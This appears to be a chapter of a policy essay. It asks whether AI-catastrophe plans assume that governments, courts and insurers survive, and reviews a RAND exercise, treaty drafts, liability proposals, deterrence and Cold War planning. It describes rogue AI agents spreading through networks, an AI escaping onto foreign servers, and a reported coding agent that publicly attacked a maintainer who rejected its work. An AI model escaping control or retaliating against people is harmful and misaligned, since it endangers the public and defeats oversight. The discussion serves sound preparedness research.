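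The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Pentagon's Emil Michael will build a system for AI laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The group's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. It isn't clear what the leaders could do if a company reported late.

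The task force could still fill some of the gaps in other plans. Its remit reportedly includes how the US government should respond to AI incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Until it reports, companies have been promised a new place to send warnings but know little about what would happen after they send one.

Clayton chairs the task force, and as Director of National Intelligence he is also one of the two officials whom the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult under the kill switch bill. An attack that cut off his office would therefore disrupt both arrangements. Governments often give new jobs to people who already have important ones, because those people have the staff and the president's attention, but this makes it more likely that a single failure will disrupt several arrangements.

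### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that simulates an AI emergency for people who might have to manage one. The runs took place over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and had a different group of participants, who needed no preparation. They played members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior US officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

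Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials of the kind who sit on the committee, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run had government experience, while the third run had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Its list does not include the Department of Homeland Security, which the kill switch bill would put in charge.

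In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the committee has to advise the president on what to do.

The second turn takes place a week later. The government has now confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate with anyone and have no known motive.

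Participants found it hard to choose a response without knowing who was to blame. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted China to join a coalition against the terrorists. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they needed China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. A committee that spent the first week preparing to confront China could alienate it before learning, in the second week, that it needed China's help more than any other country's.

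Participants identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In every run they also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they doubted that the government could do so. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made them, some of which were abroad. Participants said that the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities for it.

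The exercise assumes that the government's leadership survives. The committee can meet during the attack and again after a week of AI agents undermining economies, militaries and society. Both times it has expert briefers, staff with lists of options, and a president to advise. The scenario also gives the committee a correct attribution after seven days, so the exercise offers no evidence about how long a real investigation would take or whether it would succeed.

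Smith and colleagues reasonably chose this design because they wanted to learn what information, capabilities and plans senior officials would ask for, and they would have learned little from a committee that could not meet. But the results only show what a working committee would lack, not how likely the committee is to be working.

Some participants noticed the problem anyway. In all four runs, they expected the attack to have badly compromised critical infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy recovery, and asked for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, they said the AI agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need secure communications that people could trust.

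That request came up in only one run, even though all four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. The other three groups seem to have planned to send a great many messages without asking whether they would get through. People can't raise everything in two hours, so this is weak evidence about how the same officials would plan with months to prepare. Still, it suggests that planners can easily overlook the assumption that institutions survive, even when the scenario describes hostile software spreading through the world's networks.

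All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up in advance for discussing a rogue AI. Two groups also discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some participants thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the response depended on. The dispute is partly about compliance, because people may start carrying out their own plans if the government can no longer give instructions they trust.

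### Twelve capabilities at once

The exercise produced a long list of things a government would want, and Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out which of them it could not do without. In a pilot study from August 2026, they defined 65 government capabilities, each of which combines an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. They also collected 28 scenarios, each involving loss of control, concentration of power, a biological threat or a cyberattack.

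For each combination, the researchers asked whether the capability would apply, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and all but one of those generally needed preparation before the crisis.

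The loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding, and some required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90 per cent chance of being able to use each one, it would have about a 28 per cent chance of being able to use all 12. In practice, a single failure, such as a power cut, could remove several together. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the necessary capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". Biological scenarios required far fewer capabilities, and existing institutions could already handle parts of the response to them and to cyberattacks.

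In the pilot, coordination also appeared widely useful but rarely decisive. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis without severely harming others, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. A government that can coordinate but cannot contain a deployed AI system would therefore be poorly equipped for the worst cases.

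These numbers deserve little weight individually, because each judgement rests on at most two ratings, which came from the research team rather than outside experts. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings are informed guesses for things no state has attempted. A larger study might well find that some of the 12 capabilities have substitutes after all.

A more important limit for our purposes is that the ratings assume a "generically competent government". The ratings of whether a government could use a capability in time therefore assume that its ministers can meet, its networks work and its officials are honest. The results are probably too optimistic about a government that the crisis has already damaged. The assumption is especially problematic in the scenarios about concentration of power, where the people misusing AI might be running the government, in which case a more competent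 government would make things worse.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend two steps that a government could take now with few resources. It could choose a lead institution for each type of crisis, which would settle who must act, and it could check its contacts with AI laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators before it needs them. With little more effort, it could also choose an independent backup with authority to take over if the lead institution stopped responding.

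## Which proposals need working courts, insurers or international bodies?

Proposals that rely on courts and insurers mostly need them to work before a catastrophe. For example, a court can punish a company for a small accident years before anything worse happens. Proposals that rely on international bodies often need them to work during a catastrophe, when an international council might have to approve an urgent inspection while its members' own governments are in trouble.

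### Paying for a catastrophe in advance

Tort law lets people sue a company that injures them, which gives the company a reason to be careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this incentive is too weak for AI, because most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. In the magazine Noema, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill two million instead. If the catastrophe also closed the courts, the developer might not have to pay damages at all.

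Weil would charge developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident happens, while there is still a court to hear the case and a company to pay. The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's actual losses. In simplified form, the formula is:

P = C × U ÷ T

Here P is the punitive damages and C is the loss in the case before the court. U is the expected harm (probability times cost) from catastrophes too large to compensate. T is the total compensation the developer could have expected to pay for smaller accidents.

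Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and we value each life at $10 million. The catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so its expected cost, U, is $1 billion. The system also has a 50 per cent chance of causing one smaller accident that costs $100 million, so the expected cost of that accident, T, is $50 million. If the smaller accident happens, the developer pays $100 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages. The table shows what the developer would gain by making the system safer in different ways.

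| What the developer does | Chance of the smaller accident | Chance of the catastrophe | Punitive damages if the accident happens | Expected punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Halves the catastrophic risk | 50% | 1 in 20,000 | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Halves the risk of the smaller accident | 25% | 1 in 10,000 | $4 billion | $1 billion |
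| Eliminates the smaller accident only | 0% | 1 in 10,000 | None | None |

The formula rewards a developer for reducing the risk of catastrophe and usually gives no discount on punitive damages for preventing only small accidents. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* acknowledges the exception in the last row. A developer that prevented every accident small enough to be compensated would pay nothing, even if the catastrophe remained as likely. Courts could reduce this problem by setting the highest punitive damages for accidents that share their causes with the feared catastrophe, because a developer would then find it hard to prevent those accidents without also making the catastrophe less likely.

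Juries already estimate victims' losses, but they have little experience of estimating U. If one expert put the catastrophic risk at 1 in 1,000 and another put it at 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages in our example would be $20 billion by the first estimate and $200 million by the second. An estimate that is too high could destroy a fairly careful company, while one that is too low might have little effect on a reckless company.

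The proposal removes one part of the survival assumption, because it doesn't need a court or a solvent company after the catastrophe. It still needs both beforehand, and the company must expect both to last until the victims collect, which can take years of litigation. If a developer thinks its own technology has a 40 per cent chance of upending the legal system before it has to pay, its expected punitive damages fall from $1 billion to $600 million. The developers that expect the fastest and most dangerous progress would therefore feel the least pressure from the courts.

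American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles: victims must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within tight limits. Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove it was careless.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give liability a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. That is a good argument about prevention, but liability doesn't help much with response. Making a developer pay damages won't stop a model that is already spreading.

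### Insurance before and after

A developer with $300 million in assets cannot pay $2 billion, so it could ignore most of the charge. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil therefore proposed that developers carry liability insurance, with higher requirements for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that might have to pay the $2 billion would do some of a regulator's work, because it would want to inspect the developer's safeguards first and could raise its price or refuse to cover the model.

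Insurers can fail too. They can usually pay for house fires because few of their customers' houses burn down on the same day. If thousands of companies use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, their claims could arrive together and bankrupt the insurer. Such a common-cause failure is a bigger problem for policies that pay out after a catastrophe than for punitive damages on smaller accidents.

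Governments have dealt with uninsurable risks differently. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. Operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if damages exceed that coverage, and Congress decides what to do about losses above the limit. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Congress also agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism. These arrangements make it more likely that victims receive money, which punitive damages for an earlier accident would not do. But they need a working legislature or treasury after the disaster, and a cap on liability removes the financial incentive to prevent harm above the cap. A similar scheme for AI would therefore depend on institutions surviving the disaster in a way that Weil's proposal does not.

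### A court between the government and a model

A federal bill that Anthropic circulated, and that became public in October 2026, would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking the model.

The court would protect against a loss of integrity, because a president who disliked a company, or an official who had taken money from its rival, could not block its model merely by calling it dangerous. But the proposal would then depend on another institution working in time. Government lawyers would need evidence, much of which the developer would hold, and a judge would have to understand it and rule before the harm occurred.

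Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, an order would need no court and would stand if the department didn't answer an appeal. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the model would presumably stay unblocked if the court could not sit. This dependence on a court matters less before a model's release, when there may be weeks to argue and judges can hear urgent cases quickly. It matters much more if an attack has already disabled the courts' networks, or if several models need blocking on the same night.

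The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a model that might help someone build a weapon next year could be very dangerous without posing an imminent risk. By the time the risk was imminent, the government might have only hours to prove it. The government could act first, with the protection against abuse still in place, if it could issue a temporary order that expired unless a court confirmed it.

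### Treaties drafted before a crisis

Courts and insurers already exist, but most of the international bodies that could manage an AI catastrophe either don't exist or lack the power to do so. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, argues that better summits won't change this, because the United States and China both put national advantage first and private companies control most of the technology and the information about it. A crisis might break the deadlock by making inaction too damaging to continue.

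Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, but they identify four factors that affect whether one would lead to good rules. These are whether people see the event as an isolated fault or a shared threat, whether somebody has authority that others accept as legitimate, whether channels already exist for turning decisions into action, and whether the main parties' incentives align well enough for reforms to last. By these standards, they count the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a success and the international response to COVID-19 as a failure.

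Their third case, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, falls between the two. The ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their systems because they had not received central advice early enough. By the first evening, an independent security researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but the attack led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

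Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises usually strengthen existing institutions and rarely create new ones. They therefore recommend drafting treaties now and keeping them ready. Each draft should settle the treaty's scope and main obligations, come in separate parts that governments can match to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in cooling, as a precedent. An American-led draft was ready years before other countries agreed to it, which sped up the final agreement.

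The negotiations over cooling gases are an encouraging precedent for the months after a crisis, but less so for the first few days. The governments involved had working foreign ministries and did not have to reach agreement within hours. Ministers would still have to choose the relevant parts of a draft AI treaty, agree on them and carry them out, and Wilkinson and colleagues accept that the draft's use would depend on political will at the time.

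Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any existing institution is well suited to managing a global AI crisis. International organisations lack enforcement powers and face spending cuts, and the United States has withdrawn from several of them. Wilkinson and colleagues propose strengthening national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, by giving them money and a formal role in emergencies. Chatham House also recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance, with judicial limits to prevent abuse, and rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries. These measures would strengthen weak institutions before a crisis, but only the automatic powers and the allied teams offer much help if the crisis damages the institutions themselves.

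The paper also finds that crises are most likely to produce lasting rules when they harm all the major powers equally, because no government can then treat the damage as its rival's problem. Equal harm also weakens the assumption that institutions will survive. If an AI system disables the American, Chinese and European governments together, all three will have the same reason to cooperate, but none will be in good condition to help the others.

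### Deciding when to call other countries

Before countries can cooperate on an incident, someone must decide that it needs more than a national response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for this decision. Incidents fall into three groups: "escalate" if they need international coordination, "alert" if other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" if they need no international response.

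Three kinds of event trigger immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. The remaining criteria include how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether several small incidents have a common cause.

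The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, but less neatly for harm that builds up gradually. According to the paper, a wave of sexualised fake images reached the severity needed for escalation once the researchers assessed the images together, although it did not reach that level in any single category of harm. Officials using the criteria in an emergency would have less time to make similar judgements.

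One of the two alerts involved a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. In a faster incident, governments might agree that they need to cooperate but not know which company or country to contact.

Gomez and colleagues find that developers hold most of the early evidence about AI incidents but have the least institutional incentive to report them. They see this as a reason for mandatory reporting. They add that even perfect data from every developer would not have revealed one cluster of Russian influence operations, which intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered. Good criteria therefore depend on many kinds of institutions still working, including some that governments do not control.

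### A treaty with two vetoes

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have designed an international body with much stronger powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities.

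An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body would track chips, set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. The two powers would not have to trust this body, because each would also run its own verification effort and receive all the body's information unfiltered. This duplication is one of the draft's strengths, because two national intelligence services could still look for violations if the technical body failed or were corrupted.

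Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions and could escalate to force. Any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The party would normally have to try other measures first, such as an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both powers also have vetoes. In an emergency it could act at once, and the Executive Council would review the action.

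The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has articles on governance, disputes, enforcement and withdrawal, but they contain no procedure for the collapse of a major member state. A change of government would be less disruptive, because treaties generally bind states rather than particular leaders. A hostile new government could withdraw, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal is hard to control in practice, citing North Korea's departure from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

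If the Chinese or American government stopped functioning, nobody could cast its votes under the treaty, send its inspectors or give notice on its behalf. How the rest of the treaty worked would depend partly on whether silence counted as agreement.

| Decision | Whose approval it needs | Result if one of the two powers cannot respond |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run cannot lawfully start |
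| Tighten the training limits in an emergency | The technical body's director-general | The new limit takes effect but lapses after 30 days |
| Inspect a suspicious site | Both members of the Executive Council | The Council cannot approve the inspection |
| Sabotage or attack a dangerous project | Any party, acting alone | The action remains available |

The ban on training would remain in force by default, which fits the proposal's aim. But peaceful inspection would no longer be possible, while military action still would be, which is much less reassuring. The surviving power might see lights on in a data centre and have only its own spies to find out what was happening inside.

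Even when both governments are functioning, the consensus rule would let the United States and China each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence gathering, protected whistleblowers and the threat of force to make up for this. They also mention stronger options left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Licensed chips would stop automatically if the licensing countries disappeared, but hospitals and businesses would also lose the permitted AI systems that run on them.

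Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries outside the treaty or secret projects within member countries could defeat their plan, and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. They suggest starting with hotlines and information sharing. These steps would be useful even without the full treaty, since participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also wanted a channel to China set up in advance.

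### Deterrence without a treaty

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would need no court, council or treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that powerful states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI or risks losing control of its AI. Each state expects this, so all should be deterred from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, although governments would have to work to keep it stable.

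A state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centres or their power plants. In the worst case, it might threaten targets unrelated to AI. The threat can prevent a catastrophe only if the state detects the dangerous project in time and can distinguish it from an ordinary commercial service. Its rival must also know what would provoke an attack, and both sides must be able to stop before sabotage becomes a war.

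Suppose the cooling system fails at a Chinese data centre and ruins a training run. The cause might be an accident, American sabotage or the AI system itself. If Chinese leaders wrongly blame the United States, they may retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues think the unpredictability of training helps saboteurs because it hides their work. But hidden sabotage is a poor warning, because a government that blames a technical fault may repair the machine and try again.

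Their proposals for reducing these dangers include clear warnings about what each side would do, inspections, data centres far from cities and, eventually, jointly controlled off switches. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and "rogue regimes", because they think deterrence works only among rational actors. This restriction is their main protection against weak institutions, and it assumes that today's responsible governments will remain responsible. If a faction seized a data centre during a coup, the chips would already be in the country, and the other side might not know whom to threaten.

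Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, doubt that the standoff would stay stable. Rivals would need to be able to monitor and sabotage each other's projects, which is easier when training needs many thousands of chips in one place. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a foreign government sabotage it. Even if governments managed this, they could deter only people who were still in charge of the project. A threat to bomb the original data centre would do little to deter an AI system that had already escaped onto servers in a dozen countries.

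## Why do planners make this assumption?

Planners have some good reasons to assume that institutions will survive. The simplest is that somebody has to carry out the plan. Shutting down a data centre requires people with the keys, the training and the right to enter the building, and nearly all of them already work for a company or a government. A planner who refused to rely on any existing organisation would have to invent a new one, or appeal to the public and hope that enough people responded.

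Most crises also leave a great deal intact. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) cites figures showing that Europe's GDP fell by 13 per cent across the First World War and the influenza pandemic, 8 per cent in the Great Depression and 21 per cent in the Second World War. Most of the economy survived even these disasters. But GDP is a poor guide to whether a government works, since farms can go on producing food under an occupying army.

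Planning for moderate disasters may also save the most lives. Suppose a country expects ten AI disasters over a century that leave its government intact, and one that destroys it. A plan that relies on the government might save 2,000 lives in each of the ten and none in the worst one, or 20,000 in total. A plan that needs no government might save 10,000 lives in the worst disaster but, because it is clumsier, only 500 in each of the others, or 15,000 in total, so the first plan is better. But if the second plan could save a million lives in the worst disaster, it would be far better. The argument therefore works only if the worst case is very unlikely or if no plan would help much in it.

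Finally, existing institutions have usually led the response to past crises, and Chatham House found that crises tend to strengthen them rather than create new ones. This is a good reason to base plans on existing institutions. But the major governments were still able to meet in all three crises that Chatham House studied, so those crises are little guide to one in which governments can't meet.

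### Less flattering reasons

Planners often work for the institutions in their plans, or hope to advise them. An official at a safety regulator can easily propose a new hotline. Planning for the regulator's collapse is harder, because it means giving the regulator's powers to someone else, perhaps a rival department. Admitting weakness is also risky. If a regulator says that it could not function through a week-long power cut, its critics have a reason to cut its budget and its enemies know what to attack. It is hard to prove that these motives matter, because an official who ignored the possibility of collapse out of loyalty would write much the same plan as one who sincerely thought it unlikely.

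Preparedness is also largely a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Mengesha made this point about AI companies' crisis plans, and it applies to backups too. A cloud company that assumes a regulator will always tell it which servers to cut off doesn't have to pay engineers who could work that out without the regulator.

Both kinds of reason may affect how AI companies plan. In the Axios report *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) describes how executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it runs exercises on a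 range of scenarios but does not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

The companies' planning includes searching for worst cases, but it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believe that regulation can't pass now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. Members do need some education. After a hearing in December 2025, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) reported that they understood that AI was about to make cyberattacks much worse but did not know what to do about it. Congress could also pass a good law two months after an attack even if it didn't meet on the day itself.

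But the executives expect to lose the services that Congress uses to meet, communicate and learn what has happened. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) warned in February that an AI-enabled attack could disrupt core government systems as well as hospitals and cities. Curi reports no preparations for a Congress that cannot function. A Democratic aide, asked whether Washington could put aside its divisions, pointed to cooperation during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. That is some evidence that politicians would want to work together, but much weaker evidence that they would be able to, since neither crisis cut off Washington's electricity or telephones.

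The companies are relying on more than Congress. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and urged them to secure critical infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). A water company that improves its defences now will benefit even if Congress passes no legislation.

### The mail after a nuclear war

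American planners in the Cold War made the assumption explicit. In 1952 President Truman ordered every federal agency to plan for the "continuity of its essential functions" in an emergency, and in 1955 the head of the Post Office told every postmaster to list successors. USPS's *The Postal Service's Role in Civil Defense during the Cold War*, an official history, describes two cards that the Post Office issued in 1959, one for survivors to have their mail forwarded and one for them to tell relatives they were safe. Every post office received a carton of each. According to the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1985), the postal manual also asked people to fill out cards for the dead, so that postal workers could return their letters to the senders.

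Other agencies planned how to manage money after an attack. An executive order made the Treasury responsible for "tax and debt policies". Treasury rules would have required banks to keep their regular hours but let them limit withdrawals to prevent hoarding. Well into the 1980s, the Federal Reserve kept a wall of banknotes nine feet high in a radiation-proof centre in Culpeper, Virginia, with a forklift standing by (Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*).

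In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke calls plans like these "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for disasters they have no experience of and probably cannot control, then present them as promises they can keep. His other examples include plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident and to collect 10 million gallons of spilled oil from the sea. Clarke argues that such plans mainly serve to persuade people that a dangerous system is safe and that experts are in charge.

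In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) explains that sensible people write such plans because they treat an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. For instance, an electricity company knows how to restore power after a storm, so it adapts its storm plan for a nuclear accident. But after a nuclear accident, emergency workers might leave their posts to look after their families, and the company has had little chance to find out whether they would.

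The postal plan has a similar weakness. It set out who would replace officials who died and what transport would be available, so its planners had thought about the survival of the Post Office, but they had thought less about the survival of everyone else. When a congressional committee examined the plan in the early 1980s, members asked who would be able to write letters or pay bills after a nuclear attack, or to read the letters and deposit the payments.

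*The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* supports Clarke's view that persuasion was an important purpose. It argues that civil defence planners wanted people to believe they could survive by protecting themselves, so they presented an "ideal" nuclear war that ordinary Americans could cope with rather than a detailed picture of a devastated country.

Yet a plan can be partly a fantasy and still save lives. By January 1969 the government had prepared 160 million places in fallout shelters, many of them in post offices, and the Department of Defense estimated that these might save 18 to 30 million people. The shelters were meant for people far enough from the explosions to survive the blast but not the radiation, which is a good example of planning for the middle of the range of outcomes. But the department was responsible for civil defence, so it had an obvious reason to be optimistic.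 The shelters also needed upkeep, and by 1977 laboratory tests indicated that the stored food and medicine were probably no longer safe.

Clarke thinks some planning is useful, and he describes disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm. Guillén's main complaint is that Clarke wavers over whether fantasy documents have no effect or make disasters more likely by leading organisations to relax. A plan with no effect wastes little more than the time spent writing it, but a laboratory that relaxes because it has an impressive shutdown plan might spend less on preventing escapes. Guillén suspects that fantasy documents do make disasters more likely, but thinks Clarke needed better evidence for this.

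### What the drills showed

The government tested parts of its nuclear plans. From 1954 to 1961, cities across the country took part in an annual drill called Operation Alert, and thousands of officials practised moving to bunkers outside Washington. During one exercise, a truck blocked President Eisenhower's convoy on a narrow mountain road. When a cabinet secretary noted in 1956 that 450 people had evacuated "rather smoothly" in another, Eisenhower replied that in a real attack they would be scared, hysterical and "absolutely nuts".

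A 1962 study for the Pentagon was more discouraging than the drills. It examined where the dozen officials in the line of presidential succession were day and night. All of them were often within range of a single nuclear attack on Washington, and at those times having twelve successors was not much safer than having one.

The closest thing to a real test came on 9 November 1965, when a power failure darkened much of the Northeast. The head of the Mount Weather bunker in Virginia feared a nuclear strike and ordered his staff to report at once. Officials had worried that employees would stay at home because the bunker had no room for their families, but more than 80 per cent came. This is better evidence about compliance than a scheduled drill, though the staff may not have shared their director's fear. The bunker's buses could also collect people by road because no bomb had fallen.

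No test came close to showing that people would still post letters, pay taxes and accept banknotes just after their country had lost tens of millions of lives, and probably none could have. Some of the people involved had doubts. Martha Girard, who would have published the government's emergency regulations from Mount Weather, practised doing so on an old manual typewriter in the 1980s. She told Time that she doubted the system would work, and wondered whether it was a "sham" for her to take part and give other people confidence in it. The Postal Service kept the postal cards in stock until 2018, but nobody ever used them.

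One of the financial rules was better designed because it told bank examiners to report to the "nearest surviving" Federal Reserve Bank. There are 12 of these banks, in cities from Boston to San Francisco, so the rule could work even if only one survived, but it would be useless if there were no banking system left to examine.

### When someone else can take over

Solar geoengineering researchers have debated more openly whether a system can safely depend on institutions that might collapse. Under the most prominent proposal, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The greenhouse gases would stay in the air, so someone would have to keep spraying, perhaps for decades or centuries. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had been preventing would arrive within years, an effect researchers call termination shock.

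In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) ask what would happen if a pandemic or nuclear war stopped the spraying. Temperatures might then rise by about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate in 2013. Survivors would already be short of fuel and fertiliser, and they would have to guess which crops might grow each year because the scientists who could have told them would be gone. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out human extinction, even if humanity would have survived the first disaster alone.

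Parker and Irvine reply that this is much easier to avoid than people assume. The particles would leave the stratosphere slowly, with about 92 per cent remaining after a month and half after eight months. The planet also takes time to warm, so anyone who resumed spraying within a few months could prevent a substantial rise in temperature. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* cites a more recent study in which a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by only about 20 per cent, and the cooling then recovered quickly.

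Any country that had spare aircraft, or could get them quickly, could provide the replacement. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large programme would cost $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. The United States or China could pay for this alone with less than 1 per cent of its remaining output, even if a disaster destroyed 70 per cent of its economy. If the 20 largest economies shared the cost, global GDP would have to fall by more than 90 per cent before the programme took more than 1 per cent of their combined output.

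The two papers largely agree on what could stop the programme. Baum and colleagues accept that neither world war would have stopped one run by a broad coalition, because major industrial countries kept their technological capacity. Parker and Irvine accept that a global nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could stop it, and that spare aircraft would not help if nobody could fly them. The papers differ mainly over how much weight to give the worst case. Baum and colleagues would choose whichever policy made the permanent destruction of civilisation least likely. Parker and Irvine object to drawing policy conclusions from the worst case without considering how likely it is.

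McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, thinks that Parker and Irvine are too optimistic about politics. She points out that governments could also afford to deal with climate change, and have mostly failed to do so. She adds that spreading a system across the world does not necessarily make it safer. If the drones come from China, the nozzles from Russia and the sulphur compounds from Iran, an earthquake in China could stop the whole programme. Parker and Irvine instead envisage several countries that could each run a complete system. But her example is a useful warning against counting the countries involved in a plan without checking whether any of them could manage alone.

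Countries can build complete backups without trusting each other. Parker and Irvine note that the European Union, China and Russia each built a satellite navigation system even though they could use the American one. Rivalry might produce spare geoengineering fleets in the same way. McKinnon answers that rivalry might also give a country with a spare fleet a reason to sabotage everyone else's, since that country could then control the world's temperature.

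A plan can survive the loss of an institution if a complete replacement is beyond the reach of the same disaster and can start work before the loss does serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends similar preparations for AI, including independent backups, alternative communications and procedures for working with damaged systems. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act provides no such replacement for the Department of Homeland Security.

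Adding a second agency to the bill would be easy, but that agency would have to take over quickly. If it took three days to start work, a geoengineering programme would lose less than 1 per cent of its particles in that time, while an escaped AI model whose copies doubled every day would multiply eightfold.

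## How have institutions performed in financial crises?

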